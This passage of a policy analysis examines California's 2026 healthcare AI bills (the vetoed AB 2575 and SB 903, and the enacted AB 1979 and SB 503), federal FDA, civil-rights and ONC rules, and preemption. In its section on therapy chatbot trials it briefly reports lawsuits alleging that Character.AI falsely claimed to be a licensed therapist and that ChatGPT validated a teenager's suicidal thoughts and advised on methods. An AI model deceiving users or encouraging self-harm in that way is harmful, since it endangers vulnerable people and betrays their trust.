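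It would also have been hard to separate the override from the way the nurse carried it out. A hospital might say it suspended her because closing the alert was negligent, and she would answer that closing the alert was the override itself.

The commissioner's lack of medical knowledge would have mattered here. The bill required the commissioner to decide only whether the employer had retaliated, not whether the nurse had met the standard of care. Labor officials regularly make such decisions by looking at timing, emails and how the employer treated other people. If a hospital had suspended only the nurses who overrode the software and never those who made similar mistakes without it, an official could have noticed that without medical training. But when the only dispute is whether closing one alert was reasonable, it is difficult to judge the hospital's motive without forming some view on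 the medical question.

Lawmakers could have met both objections by protecting a nurse whenever the override contributed to her punishment and by letting the commissioner ask the nursing or medical board for an opinion. The first change would have strengthened the bill but also increased hospitals' opposition to it. Newsom's objections were better reasons to amend the bill than to abandon its aim. He apparently agreed, since Holland & Knight report that both veto messages praised the bills' goals and urged lawmakers to return to them.

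### What still protects a nurse who overrides AI

From January 2027, AB 1979's duty to preserve clinicians' judgment will help the nurse only indirectly. The law leaves enforcement mainly to the licensing boards, as Sheppard explains, and gives a suspended nurse no way to recover her pay.

Older laws may protect health workers who override AI. Section 1278.5 of the Health and Safety Code forbids hospitals to retaliate against employees, doctors and other health workers who complain about the quality of care to the hospital, its accreditor or a government agency. If the hospital punishes someone within 120 days of the complaint, the law presumes that the complaint was the reason unless the hospital rebuts this. Remedies include reinstatement and lost wages.

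This law's weakness is that it protects complaints but not overrides. A nurse who closes a false alert and moves on to the next patient has reported nothing. If she writes to her manager that the software keeps raising false alarms for dialysis patients and that someone will eventually miss a real one, she has made a report about patient care, and suspending her later would be much riskier for the hospital.

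Labor Code section 1102.5 protects employees in every industry who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law, or who refuse to take part in one. Once AB 1979 is operative, a nurse could report that her hospital was using AI to instruct medical assistants in work that needs a licence. She could also refuse an order to change a dose on the software's advice alone if she had no authority to prescribe. The section would probably protect her less if she merely disagreed with a lawful recommendation.

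Where section 1102.5 applies, its test is easier for the employee than AB 2575's. She has to show that her report or refusal contributed to the punishment. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished her anyway. She can also sue, whereas AB 2575 provided only for a complaint to the commissioner.

The vetoed bill might still have helped a dismissed nurse in court in another way. Its section on workers' rights declared it California's public policy that workers providing direct care be free to use their professional judgment. California courts let dismissed employees sue when the dismissal violates a fundamental public policy set out in law, and the nurse's lawyer would have relied on that declaration. AB 1979 contains no such declaration, but the lawyer could argue that the duty it imposes expresses the same policy.

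A nurse who thinks an AI system is wrong should record why and promptly report the problem in writing. Many hospital nurses also have union contracts that require a good reason for discipline and let them challenge it before an arbitrator. AB 2575 would have made the most difference for a nurse without such a contract who correctly overrides the software but doesn't report the problem.

### What SB 903 would have allowed in therapy

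The final text of SB 903, available in GovBuddy's *SB 903* (2026), covered services that diagnose or treat a mental health or substance use disorder. Anyone providing these services could generally have used AI only for support, such as scheduling, billing, preparing notes and tracking a client's progress. The bill would have allowed some clinical uses if a licensed professional reviewed and approved them.

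| Use of AI | Condition in SB 903 |
|---|---|
| Scheduling, reminders, billing | None beyond existing law |
| Recording or transcribing a session | The client's informed consent |
| Diagnoses, treatment plans, therapeutic decisions | A licensed professional's approval |
| Detecting emotions or mental states | A licensed professional's approval |
| Deciding how urgently someone needs therapy | A licensed professional's approval |
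| Conducting therapy in conversation with a client | A licensed professional's approval, or federal clearance for that use and compliance with HIPAA |

The rule on conversation would have had the greatest effect on chatbots. A therapist can approve a treatment plan in a few minutes but cannot realistically approve every message in a live chat before the client sees it. In practice, a company would have needed clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It would also have had to comply with HIPAA, which does not normally apply to consumer apps. The bill did not explain what compliance would mean for a company that HIPAA does not cover.

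A therapist who wanted AI to transcribe a session would have had to tell the client, explain the tool's specific purpose and get explicit consent. The client could agree aloud or in writing and could withdraw consent later. Accepting general terms of use did not count as consent, and a client who refused kept all their rights to care. The official digest describes consent as also necessary before AI screens a person, but the bill required it only for recording or transcribing the screening.

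Clients still have some of these protections despite the veto. California's eavesdropping law already makes it a crime to record a confidential conversation, such as a therapy session, without everyone's consent. But it does not require the therapist to explain what the AI is for or guarantee care to a client who refuses.

The psychotherapy bill would have barred companies from advertising a companion chatbot as a therapist or as providing therapy. A companion chatbot is an AI system that converses like a person, can meet a user's social needs and can maintain a relationship over many conversations. The bill would have exempted religious counseling, peer support, academic research and self-help materials that were not presented as psychotherapy.

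The bill would therefore not have covered much of the emotional support that people now get from AI, such as when someone talks about a divorce with a general chatbot that isn't sold as therapy. Another of Padilla's laws, SB 243 of 2025, requires companion chatbot companies to have procedures for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts.

SB 903 also barred the licensing board from disciplining a therapist for a feature that broke the rules if the employer required the tool and the therapist could not control the feature. The employer was responsible for deploying the tool lawfully. AB 1979 has no similar provision for individual clinicians, although its duties fall mainly on organizations.

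### Supporters and opponents of SB 903

Four groups sponsored the bill: the state's associations of psychologists, of marriage and family therapists and of behavioral health agencies, and the National Union of Healthcare Workers. School counselors, the state labor federation and the California State PTA also supported it, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 903 (Padilla)* (2026). The California Board of Behavioral Sciences took the position "support if amended" on the July version.

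The sponsors argued that AI relies on statistical patterns and cannot reliably recognize a crisis or the subtle cues that trained clinicians notice. They added that a therapist answers to a licensing board. Senator Steve Padilla said AI could be a tool for professionals but "cannot be the professional itself", according to his office's *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*.

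The sponsoring union also had a particular employer in mind, Kaiser Permanente. In July it complained to state and federal authorities that Kaiser used an algorithm, without oversight from a licensed clinician, to recommend levels of care for people seeking mental health treatment. World Journal's *加州新法 禁AI獨立執行醫療任務 須確保由專業人員判斷決策* reports that a Kaiser spokesperson did not respond to questions about the complaint but said clinicians, not AI, make decisions about care. If the union's account is right, SB 903 would have required a clinician to approve each of those recommendations.

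The California Hospital Association and the California Medical Association opposed the bill unless lawmakers amended it. So did TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce, ATA Action and the remote-care companies Teladoc Health and TimelyCare. The hospital and medical associations argued that the ban was unnecessary because licensing law already forbids psychotherapy by AI, and that the rest of the bill would restrict screening and scheduling tools that direct patients to the right care.

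Lawmakers partly addressed this objection. The June version banned AI outright from detecting emotions and from judging how urgently a person needed care, but the July amendments allowed both with a professional's approval. The final text also let AI handle appointments, advise a person in serious distress to see a professional, and score a standard questionnaire.

The questionnaire exception was narrow. If a patient filled out a nine-question depression questionnaire on a clinic's website, software could add up the score and send it to a therapist, but it could not use the score to offer the patient an earlier appointment unless a professional approved. TechNet's California director, Robert Boykin, called this requirement a "clinician bottleneck" at a time when every county is short of behavioral health workers, according to Canadian Lawyer's *California pitches bill to block use of artificial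 intelligence chatbots*.

Both sides cited the shortage of mental health providers. Padilla's office said that nearly a third of Californians live in areas with too few of them, and that this is one reason people turn to chatbots that may harm them. Boykin cited the shortage as a reason not to make clinicians approve routine sorting. His argument is strongest for people with mild problems, who may wait days for someone to approve an obvious decision, and weakest for a suicidal person whom the software rates as low risk. Nobody would check that rating if clinicians reviewed only the cases the software rated urgent.

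### Why Newsom found SB 903 too broad

Newsom agreed more with the opponents. According to Holland & Knight, he wrote that the bill's definitions and scope were so broad that they would harm legitimate clinical tools not intended to replace psychotherapy. National Law Review's *AI in Psychotherapy* reports that he complained the bill would restrict the tools clinicians could use, and quotes his example of "requiring routine screening determinations to receive direct approval".

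The objection about screening is fair, because the bill treated every decision about urgency or level of care alike. A narrower version could let software book appointments for people with low scores and require a professional to check the rest, along with a sample of the low scores. The burden of approval seems small for other tools. A note-taking program that records that a client seemed tearful has arguably detected an emotion, but the therapist has to read and sign the note anyway.

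Despite the veto, a clinic very probably cannot leave the screening to AI, because judging the risk of suicide would count as a licensed function, which AB 1979 does not let AI perform independently. But AB 1979 covers only health facilities, clinics and physicians' practices, so it usually does not apply to a marriage and family therapist in private practice or a company that offers a therapy app directly to the public. SB 903 would have covered both.

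### What trials of therapy chatbots have found

The bill's sponsors named "Therabot" among the products that companies advertise as AI therapists. Heinz and colleagues tested a chatbot of that name, developed at Dartmouth College, in a randomized trial published in the journal NEJM AI in March 2025. They assigned 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder, either to use Therabot for four weeks or to go on a waiting list.

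Among participants with depression, scores on a standard 27-point questionnaire fell by an average of 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 points without it. The difference was substantial and persisted four weeks after treatment ended. Anxiety and concerns about eating and weight also improved more in the Therabot group.

The trial can't show whether Therabot works as well as a therapist, because the comparison group received no treatment. People who know they are on a waiting list may also report less improvement than they otherwise would. The researchers monitored the conversations so they could step in if someone was in danger, a safeguard that the buyer of a cheap app can't count on.

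Earlier evidence comes from Woebot, which delivered cognitive behavioral therapy, a treatment that helps people change harmful patterns of thinking, using replies its makers had written in advance. According to the committee's analysis, a 2017 trial of 70 college students found less depression and anxiety after two weeks with Woebot. Depression did fall more in the Woebot group than in the group that received only an e-book, but anxiety fell in both. Woebot's consumer app, which had served about 1.5 million people, closed in 2025. The committee attributed the closure to difficulties with FDA authorization and competition from chatbots such as ChatGPT.

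The analysis also states that therapy chatbots have about half the effect of ordinary cognitive behavioral therapy. That figure comes from a post on a blog called Build MVP Fast, so lawmakers should not have given it much weight.

The best-known reports of harm involve chatbots that were not built to provide treatment. The mother of Sewell Setzer III, who killed himself in 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, alleged that the chatbot had claimed to have been a licensed therapist since 1999. The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, allege that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts and gave him advice on methods. These cases are a strong argument for safeguards on companion and general chatbots, and for stopping them from posing as therapists, but they provide little evidence about the risks of a chatbot that clinicians designed, tested and supervised.

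SB 903 would have handled this difference fairly well. Its research exemption would have allowed an academic trial like Dartmouth's, and FDA clearance would have given a successful product a way to reach patients. Woebot's closure suggests that a small developer might not be able to afford that route.

### Illinois, Nevada and Utah

In 2025, Illinois became the first state to ban AI therapy. Padilla's bill took its formal name, the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, from the Illinois law. Nevada and Utah passed very different laws the same year.

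| State | Therapy chatbots for the public | Therapists' own use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Therapy must come from a qualified professional | AI may suggest treatment if the therapist approves; it may not detect emotions |
| Nevada | Companies may not offer them or claim that AI can provide therapy | Administrative tasks only, in general |
| Utah | Legal if the chatbot discloses that it is AI | No similar limit in the chatbot law |
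| California (SB 903, vetoed) | FDA clearance and HIPAA compliance, or a professional's approval | Clinical uses with a professional's approval |

National Law Review considers SB 903 closest to the laws of Colorado and Maine, which let AI suggest treatments if a clinician approves them. The California bill was more permissive on emotion detection than Illinois law, which makes no exception for a therapist's approval.

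A company selling a chatbot for depression could therefore operate in Utah after adding a notice, but would have to stay out of Nevada. Utah's approach keeps help available to people who can't find or afford a therapist. But knowing that the adviser is a machine does not help a depressed person judge whether the advice is safe. Nevada's ban protects people from bad products but also denies them good ones, and some people will turn to general chatbots that nobody tested for therapy.

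Without SB 903, California has no rule written for such a company. AB 489 forbids it to imply that a licensed human is providing the care, and AB 1979 may require it to keep users' health information confidential. If the hospitals and doctors were right that licensing law already prohibits AI psychotherapy, the company may be breaking the law anyway. But that law was written when only people could give therapy, and the company would argue that software offering exercises and encouragement is not practising a profession, a dispute that SB 903 would have mostly settled.

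### The bills' prospects in 2027

The legislature can override a governor's veto with a two-thirds vote in each house. SB 903 had passed by much more than that, while AB 2575's 51 votes in the Assembly were three short. Lawmakers did not override the veto of SB 903, however, and they have not overridden any veto since around 1980. The legislative session ended on November 30, so supporters have to introduce new bills.

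The new session convenes on December 7, 2026. Padilla has said he will reintroduce his bill, according to National Law Review. He could start by exempting low-risk screening, which would answer the most specific criticism in Newsom's veto message and might reduce the hospitals' opposition. Ortega's bill would be harder to pass because its vote was closer and because replacing "solely" with a test that nurses could meet would give employers more reason to fight it.

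Newsom's term ends in January, so he will not decide on a new version of either bill. According to CBS News, the candidates to succeed him are Xavier Becerra, a Democrat, and Steve Hilton, a Republican. The winner of November's election need not accept Newsom's reasons for the vetoes or honor his invitation to try again.

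## Federal rules on medical AI and the risk of preemption

California hospitals must follow federal rules on clinical AI as well as AB 1979 and SB 503. The federal rules come from three offices within the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). The FDA regulates some clinical software as medical devices. The Office for Civil Rights enforces a rule barring discrimination through tools that support decisions about patients. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies electronic records software, and it is about to drop most of its rules on what developers must disclose about the AI in that software.

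| Federal rules | Who has the duties | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FDA device rules | Makers of software that counts as a device | In force, with looser guidance since January |
| Section 1557 rule on decision support tools | Hospitals, practices and insurers that receive federal money | In force, but enforcement is doubtful |
| ONC transparency rules | Developers of certified records software | Repeal takes effect December 28 |

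### Which software the FDA regulates

In 2016, Congress exempted some decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency issued on January 6, explains how it reads the exemption. According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and a guide from the CITI Program, a research training organization, exempt software must meet four conditions:

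- it does not analyze medical images or signals from diagnostic equipment;
- it works from medical information, such as a patient's records or published guidelines;
- it supports a health professional's decision and does not make the decision itself;
- it lets the professional review the basis for its advice, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

A program that checks a patient's drugs against published guidelines and shows the doctor its reasons can meet all four. Software that looks for bleeding on CT scans can't, because it analyzes images. A deterioration score is harder to classify. It uses ordinary records, but the FDA may treat a series of vital signs as a pattern, and a nurse answering an urgent alert has little time to review the basis for it.

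The January guidance replaced a stricter version from 2022. The FDA had objected to software that gave a clinician one recommendation instead of several options. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that the agency will now use "enforcement discretion" if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This means the FDA may still consider the software a device but does not intend to enforce the device rules against it.

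The FDA issued the guidance without first asking for public comment. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls this unusual for changes of this size. The guidance is also non-binding (National Law Review, *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh*, 2026), so a later commissioner could reverse it.

AB 1979 and SB 503 define a clinical decision support system by the purpose of its output, so they apply to both software that the FDA regulates and software that it exempts. A tool that offers a single recommendation now faces less federal oversight, but a California hospital must still preserve its clinicians' ability to reject the recommendation.

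The FDA's condition that doctors be able to review the basis for software's advice resembles AB 1979's duty to preserve judgment, but it applies to the product rather than the workplace. A hospital could buy software that explains its advice fully and then give doctors only fifteen seconds to read the explanation. The software might still be exempt from FDA regulation, but the hospital could be violating AB 1979. Neither rule requires proof that a doctor read the explanation.

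In other respects, California requires less than the FDA. Neither state law requires a developer to prove that a tool works before selling it, whereas the FDA reviews many devices before they go on sale. The FDA also generally treats decision support for patients and caregivers as a device, according to the CITI Program, but SB 503 does not cover a symptom checker that a company develops only for consumers.

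SB 503 may require a developer to change a device that the FDA has already reviewed. For example, if the maker of a skin-lesion classifier retrains it on more images of dark skin, the new version may need another FDA review. The state and federal rules don't directly conflict, because the company can apply for that review or get the FDA to authorize planned changes in advance. In the meantime, it can tell hospitals about the classifier's weakness on dark skin.

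### The federal rule on discrimination

Section 1557 of the 2010 Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination based on race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programs that receive federal money. Medicare and Medicaid payments count as federal money, so the section covers nearly every hospital. In 2024, HHS issued a rule applying this ban to "patient care decision support tools" (section 92.210; Federal Register, 2024).

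The rule requires hospitals, practices and insurers to make reasonable efforts to find tools that use one of those traits as an input, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination. It covers everything from simple flowcharts to advanced AI, according to Mondaq's *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI*. HHS judges each case by the organization's resources and the tool's complexity. Fierce Healthcare's *HHS restores nondiscrimination protections, expands provisions to telehealth, AI* reported that HHS added the "reasonable" tests after commenters said users can't always override a bad algorithm. HHS declined to require hospitals to tell patients when they use AI.

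| | Section 1557 rule | SB 503 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | No duties unless covered for another reason | Must look for bias, reduce it and supply documents |
| Insurers | Covered if federally funded | Not covered |
| Practices without federal money | Not covered | Covered |
| Tools that don't use AI | Covered | Not covered |
| Age discrimination | Covered | Not covered |
| What triggers the search for bias | A protected trait among the inputs | A foreseeable risk of biased impacts |
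| Regular monitoring | Not expressly required | Required |

The difference in triggers matters for the examples lawmakers used to support SB 503. A hospital carrying out the federal duty to search would have found the 2007 birth calculator, because it used race as an input. SB 503 may not cover that calculator. The cost algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied did not use race, so a hospital could have searched the algorithm's inputs and found nothing. The federal rule also generally forbids discrimination through such tools, but it doesn't specify where a hospital should look for it.

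The California Hospital Association wrote that federal law already required what an earlier version of SB 503 would have required of providers. This was largely true of the version that copied the federal rule, but less true of the enacted law, which covers a tool's effects and requires hospitals to keep monitoring them.

The federal rule, section 92.210, remains in force. In October 2025, a court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 regulations that extended the ban on sex discrimination to gender identity. HHS listed those parts in a notice in the Federal Register (2026). The list does not include section 92.210, and HHS confirmed in the notice that the other provisions still apply.

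Whether HHS will enforce the rule is much less certain. Organizations had to comply by May 1, 2025, but the American College of Radiology noted that HHS had removed several compliance resources from its website and that a reorganization had made the department's intentions unclear.

In July 2026, HHS (2026) announced that it was ending disparate-impact liability under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers race, color and national origin. A practice has a disparate impact if it harms one group more than another, whether or not anyone intended it. The change took effect immediately, without a public comment period, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*.

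That change did not repeal section 92.210, and Milbank Memorial Fund's *The Trump Administration Comes for Title VI* argues that section 1557 also follows a disparate-impact model. But the same civil rights office enforces both laws, so it will probably not prioritize cases about bias in clinical AI, which is usually unintended. SB 503 therefore matters more than a comparison of the texts suggests, although it names no agency to enforce it.

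### The end of federal model cards

ONC's certification program is voluntary for developers, but hospitals and physicians need certified health records software to avoid lower Medicare payments. In 2024, 99 percent of hospitals and 91 percent of physicians reported having it, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). ONC can therefore influence most of the market.

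Healthcare Dive reported that a rule ONC finalized in late 2023 required certified developers to let users see how a predictive tool should be used, what its known risks were and how the developer maintained it. This information was in effect a model card for each tool. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) lists nine categories of information, including the tool's purpose, the data used to develop it, steps to make it fair, and results from testing outside the original setting. Developers also had to manage the tools' risks and review the information every year.

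On October 28, 2026, ONC published a final rule, HTI-5, that removes these model card requirements, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*. The removal takes effect on December 28, four days before SB 503's duties begin. ONC kept a narrower standard for decision support. It had proposed removing 34 of the program's 60 certification criteria but removed 14.

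ONC argued that most clinicians lacked the time or training to use the information, and that there was no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had looked at it. It also argued that the expected savings had not appeared, that competitors outside the program did not have to provide the cards, and that removing the requirement would encourage innovation. Attorney General Rob Bonta, who is married to AB 1979's author, answered these points in a February letter from the California Department of Justice (2026).

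Bonta cited a survey in which about 90 percent of more than 150 respondents called transparency about AI important. This is weak evidence, since the respondents belonged to the Coalition for Health AI, which promotes model cards, and people can call information important without reading it. His better evidence was that the coalition had introduced its own cards in 36 health systems. ONC assumes that the cards are mainly for bedside clinicians, but a hospital's purchasing committee has more time to read one and can refuse to buy the product.

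Bonta also warned that hospitals would find it harder to comply with section 1557 without the cards. A hospital can't easily check whether a tool uses race if the vendor won't disclose the tool's inputs. The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the requirement too, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*.

SB 503 will replace part of what ONC removed. From January 1, if a certified records system includes a sepsis alert that may work less well for some racial groups, its developer must give California hospitals the documents SB 503 requires. The same duty applies to uncertified software, which partly answers the complaint about competitors. But SB 503 requires documents only for tools with a known or foreseeable risk of biased impacts, a limit the federal rule didn't have. SB 503 also doesn't expressly require results from outside testing or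 an annual review.

Developers that already have model cards can reuse much of the information. ATA Action wanted California to accept documents prepared for federal regulators, but the federal government will no longer require one of the most useful of these documents for certified software. Hospitals in states without a law like SB 503 will have to negotiate for the information in their contracts. They may not save money, because ONC expects developers to invest their savings instead of cutting prices. ONC is already working on another rule, HTI-6, and could propose it before the end of the year, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026).

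### A device that diagnoses eye disease by itself

The hardest conflict between federal and state rules concerns devices that the FDA has authorized to work without a clinician reading the images they analyze. The best-known is LumineticsCore, which the FDA authorized in 2018 under the name IDx-DR. It tests adults with diabetes for diabetic retinopathy, damage to blood vessels at the back of the eye that can cause blindness.

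A trained assistant photographs both eyes and the software analyzes the pictures, so a clinic without an eye specialist can test patients during an ordinary visit. If the software finds more than mild disease, it advises a referral to an eye specialist, and otherwise another test in 12 months. In the trial that supported its authorization, the device detected more than mild disease in about 87 percent of the patients who had it and gave a correct negative result to about 91 percent of those who did not.

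AB 1979 bars clinics from using AI to "independently perform" a clinical function that the law reserves for licensed people. There is a straightforward case for applying the ban to this device, because examining an eye for disease is diagnosis and the Medical Board of California takes the position that AI may not diagnose patients. The FDA authorized the device because it can work without a clinician's interpretation, and the billing code for such tests describes "autonomous analysis and report".

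The chaptered text reproduced by GovBuddy has no exception for devices that the FDA has authorized. Lawmakers could have written one, as they did for FDA-cleared products in SB 903 during the same session. FDA authorization allows a company to sell a device for a particular use, but does not give the device a California medical licence.

The clinic would argue that the device only performs a test and the physician makes the diagnosis. A laboratory machine can measure blood sugar without a doctor watching, and the doctor then uses the number to diagnose diabetes. Similarly, a physician orders the eye test, receives the result and decides what to do about it, so on this view the software does not act independently. The clinic could add that lawmakers would have been clearer if they had meant to ban a test that had been on the market for eight years.

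The comparison with blood tests is useful but imperfect, because a doctor must interpret a blood sugar measurement, while the eye device reports whether the patient has a disease. The clinic's position is stronger after a positive result, because a specialist will examine the patient. After a negative result, the patient may go home for a year without any clinician having looked at the photographs. A physician who considers the patient's symptoms and decides when to repeat the test exercises at least some judgment, but a clinic that sends patients home on the device's result alone has a much weaker defense.

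The question is unsettled because AB 1979 is not yet in force. A cautious clinic could ask its licensing board for guidance before January. It could also have an eye specialist read every photograph remotely, but that would remove much of the device's advantage. The separate ban on AI directing unlicensed staff is less of a problem, because retaking a blurred photograph probably isn't a licensed function.

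If a court decided that AB 1979 did ban the device, its manufacturer could argue that federal law preempts, or displaces, the state rule. The federal device statute forbids states to impose safety or effectiveness requirements that differ from the FDA's or add to them. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court applied this clause to a device that had passed the FDA's most demanding review. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), it had refused to apply the clause to a device that the FDA cleared based on its similarity to an older one.

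The FDA authorized LumineticsCore through a different route, for new kinds of devices with low or moderate risk, and set special requirements for its category. Those requirements give the manufacturer a stronger argument for preemption than the one that failed in *Lohr*. But the FDA's own regulations say the preemption clause does not generally displace state licensing rules for medicine, optometry and other health professions, and AB 1979 regulates who may perform clinical work, not the device's design. California therefore probably has the better argument on preemption, though it is unclear whether AB 1979 bans the device.

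SB 503 is more exposed to this clause because it imposes duties on developers. A manufacturer could argue that the duty to reduce bias is an additional safety requirement. The argument would be strongest for devices that went through the most demanding review and weakest for software that the FDA exempts, because the clause covers only devices.

### What Executive Order 14365 can do

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025, calling for a national AI policy with as few burdens as possible. An executive order directs how federal agencies use powers they already have. It can't repeal a state law or excuse a hospital from following one. Only the Constitution, an act of Congress, or a regulation that Congress authorized can override state law.

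The order can still put pressure on states. It directs the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify laws it considers too burdensome. States with such laws may lose part of their federal broadband funding, and agencies must consider attaching similar conditions to other grants. The order also calls for the president's advisers to draft a law that would preempt state AI rules. That draft is supposed to leave some subjects to the states, such as child safety, but the order does not list healthcare among them.

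SB 503 is the most likely target of the three California laws. The order criticizes a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, on the theory that preventing unequal results may force AI to produce false ones. The order also directs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that require changes to truthful AI outputs.

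This theory doesn't fit the best-known medical examples well. A skin-cancer classifier that misses fewer melanomas on dark skin gives more accurate answers. Correcting the 2019 cost algorithm likewise made its score a better measure of illness. The theory would be stronger if a developer changed accurate risk estimates only to make groups' averages match, but SB 503 doesn't require that. An FTC policy statement also wouldn't bind the courts.

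The Justice Department could argue that SB 503 burdens trade between states, because a developer in Texas must prepare documents for customers in California. The Supreme Court made such claims harder in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions, even though most of the farms were elsewhere. Like the pork law, SB 503 treats Californian and outside companies the same. AB 1979's rules on clinical work and SB 947's rules on discipline are closer to the licensing and employment laws that states have long enacted, so they would probably be even harder to challenge on this ground.

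No lawsuit against any of the three laws appears to have been filed. A company would have unusual difficulty challenging SB 503 in federal court before it takes effect, because the law doesn't name an official who enforces it. Companies generally can't sue a state directly in federal court, so they sue the enforcing official instead. The federal government doesn't have this problem because it can sue California itself.

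Congress could resolve most of these uncertainties, but it has not passed a general law preempting state AI rules. In 2025, the House approved a ten-year ban on enforcing many such rules as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. A later attempt to attach preemption to a defense bill also failed. Any bill that has not passed when the present Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will expire and have to be reintroduced.

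### One national standard or state rules

The case for a national standard is strongest for products. A developer usually sells the same sepsis alert in every state, with the same training data and error rates. If fifty states required different documents, the developer would spend money rewriting the same facts, and a small company might stop selling in some states. Testing for bias also works better with data from many hospitals, especially for rare diseases and small patient groups. The FDA has experts and legal powers that a state medical board lacks.

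SB 503 lets developers follow nationally recognized industry standards, which reduces the problem of states requiring different documents. If other states did the same, one well-designed model card might satisfy them all. The Regulatory Review suggests a federal version in which hospitals could check the information automatically as the software changed. That would be more useful than a document that hospitals read once, when they buy the product.

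The case for state rules is strongest when they concern people and workplaces. States already license clinicians and investigate complaints against them. In NPR's *Trump's HHS shelves threat to withhold Medicare and Medicaid funding* (2026), a story about care for transgender young people, former HHS general counsel Sam Bagenstos said the Medicare Act leaves the practice of medicine to the states. His argument would limit what HHS can do through Medicare funding, but Congress could still pass a new law on medical AI.

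State rules can also protect patients when federal policy changes, because a new president can't repeal state laws, although states can still change them. ONC's requirement for model cards will have lasted only about two years, and HHS has narrowed its civil rights enforcement without first asking for public comment.

A sensible division would have national rules set the tests and documents required for each product, while states decide who may use it and who is responsible for the result. This would work only if the national rules imposed real duties. If Congress blocked SB 503 without replacing it, a hospital buying a sepsis alert in January would have no federal or state right to see how the developer had tested it for bias.
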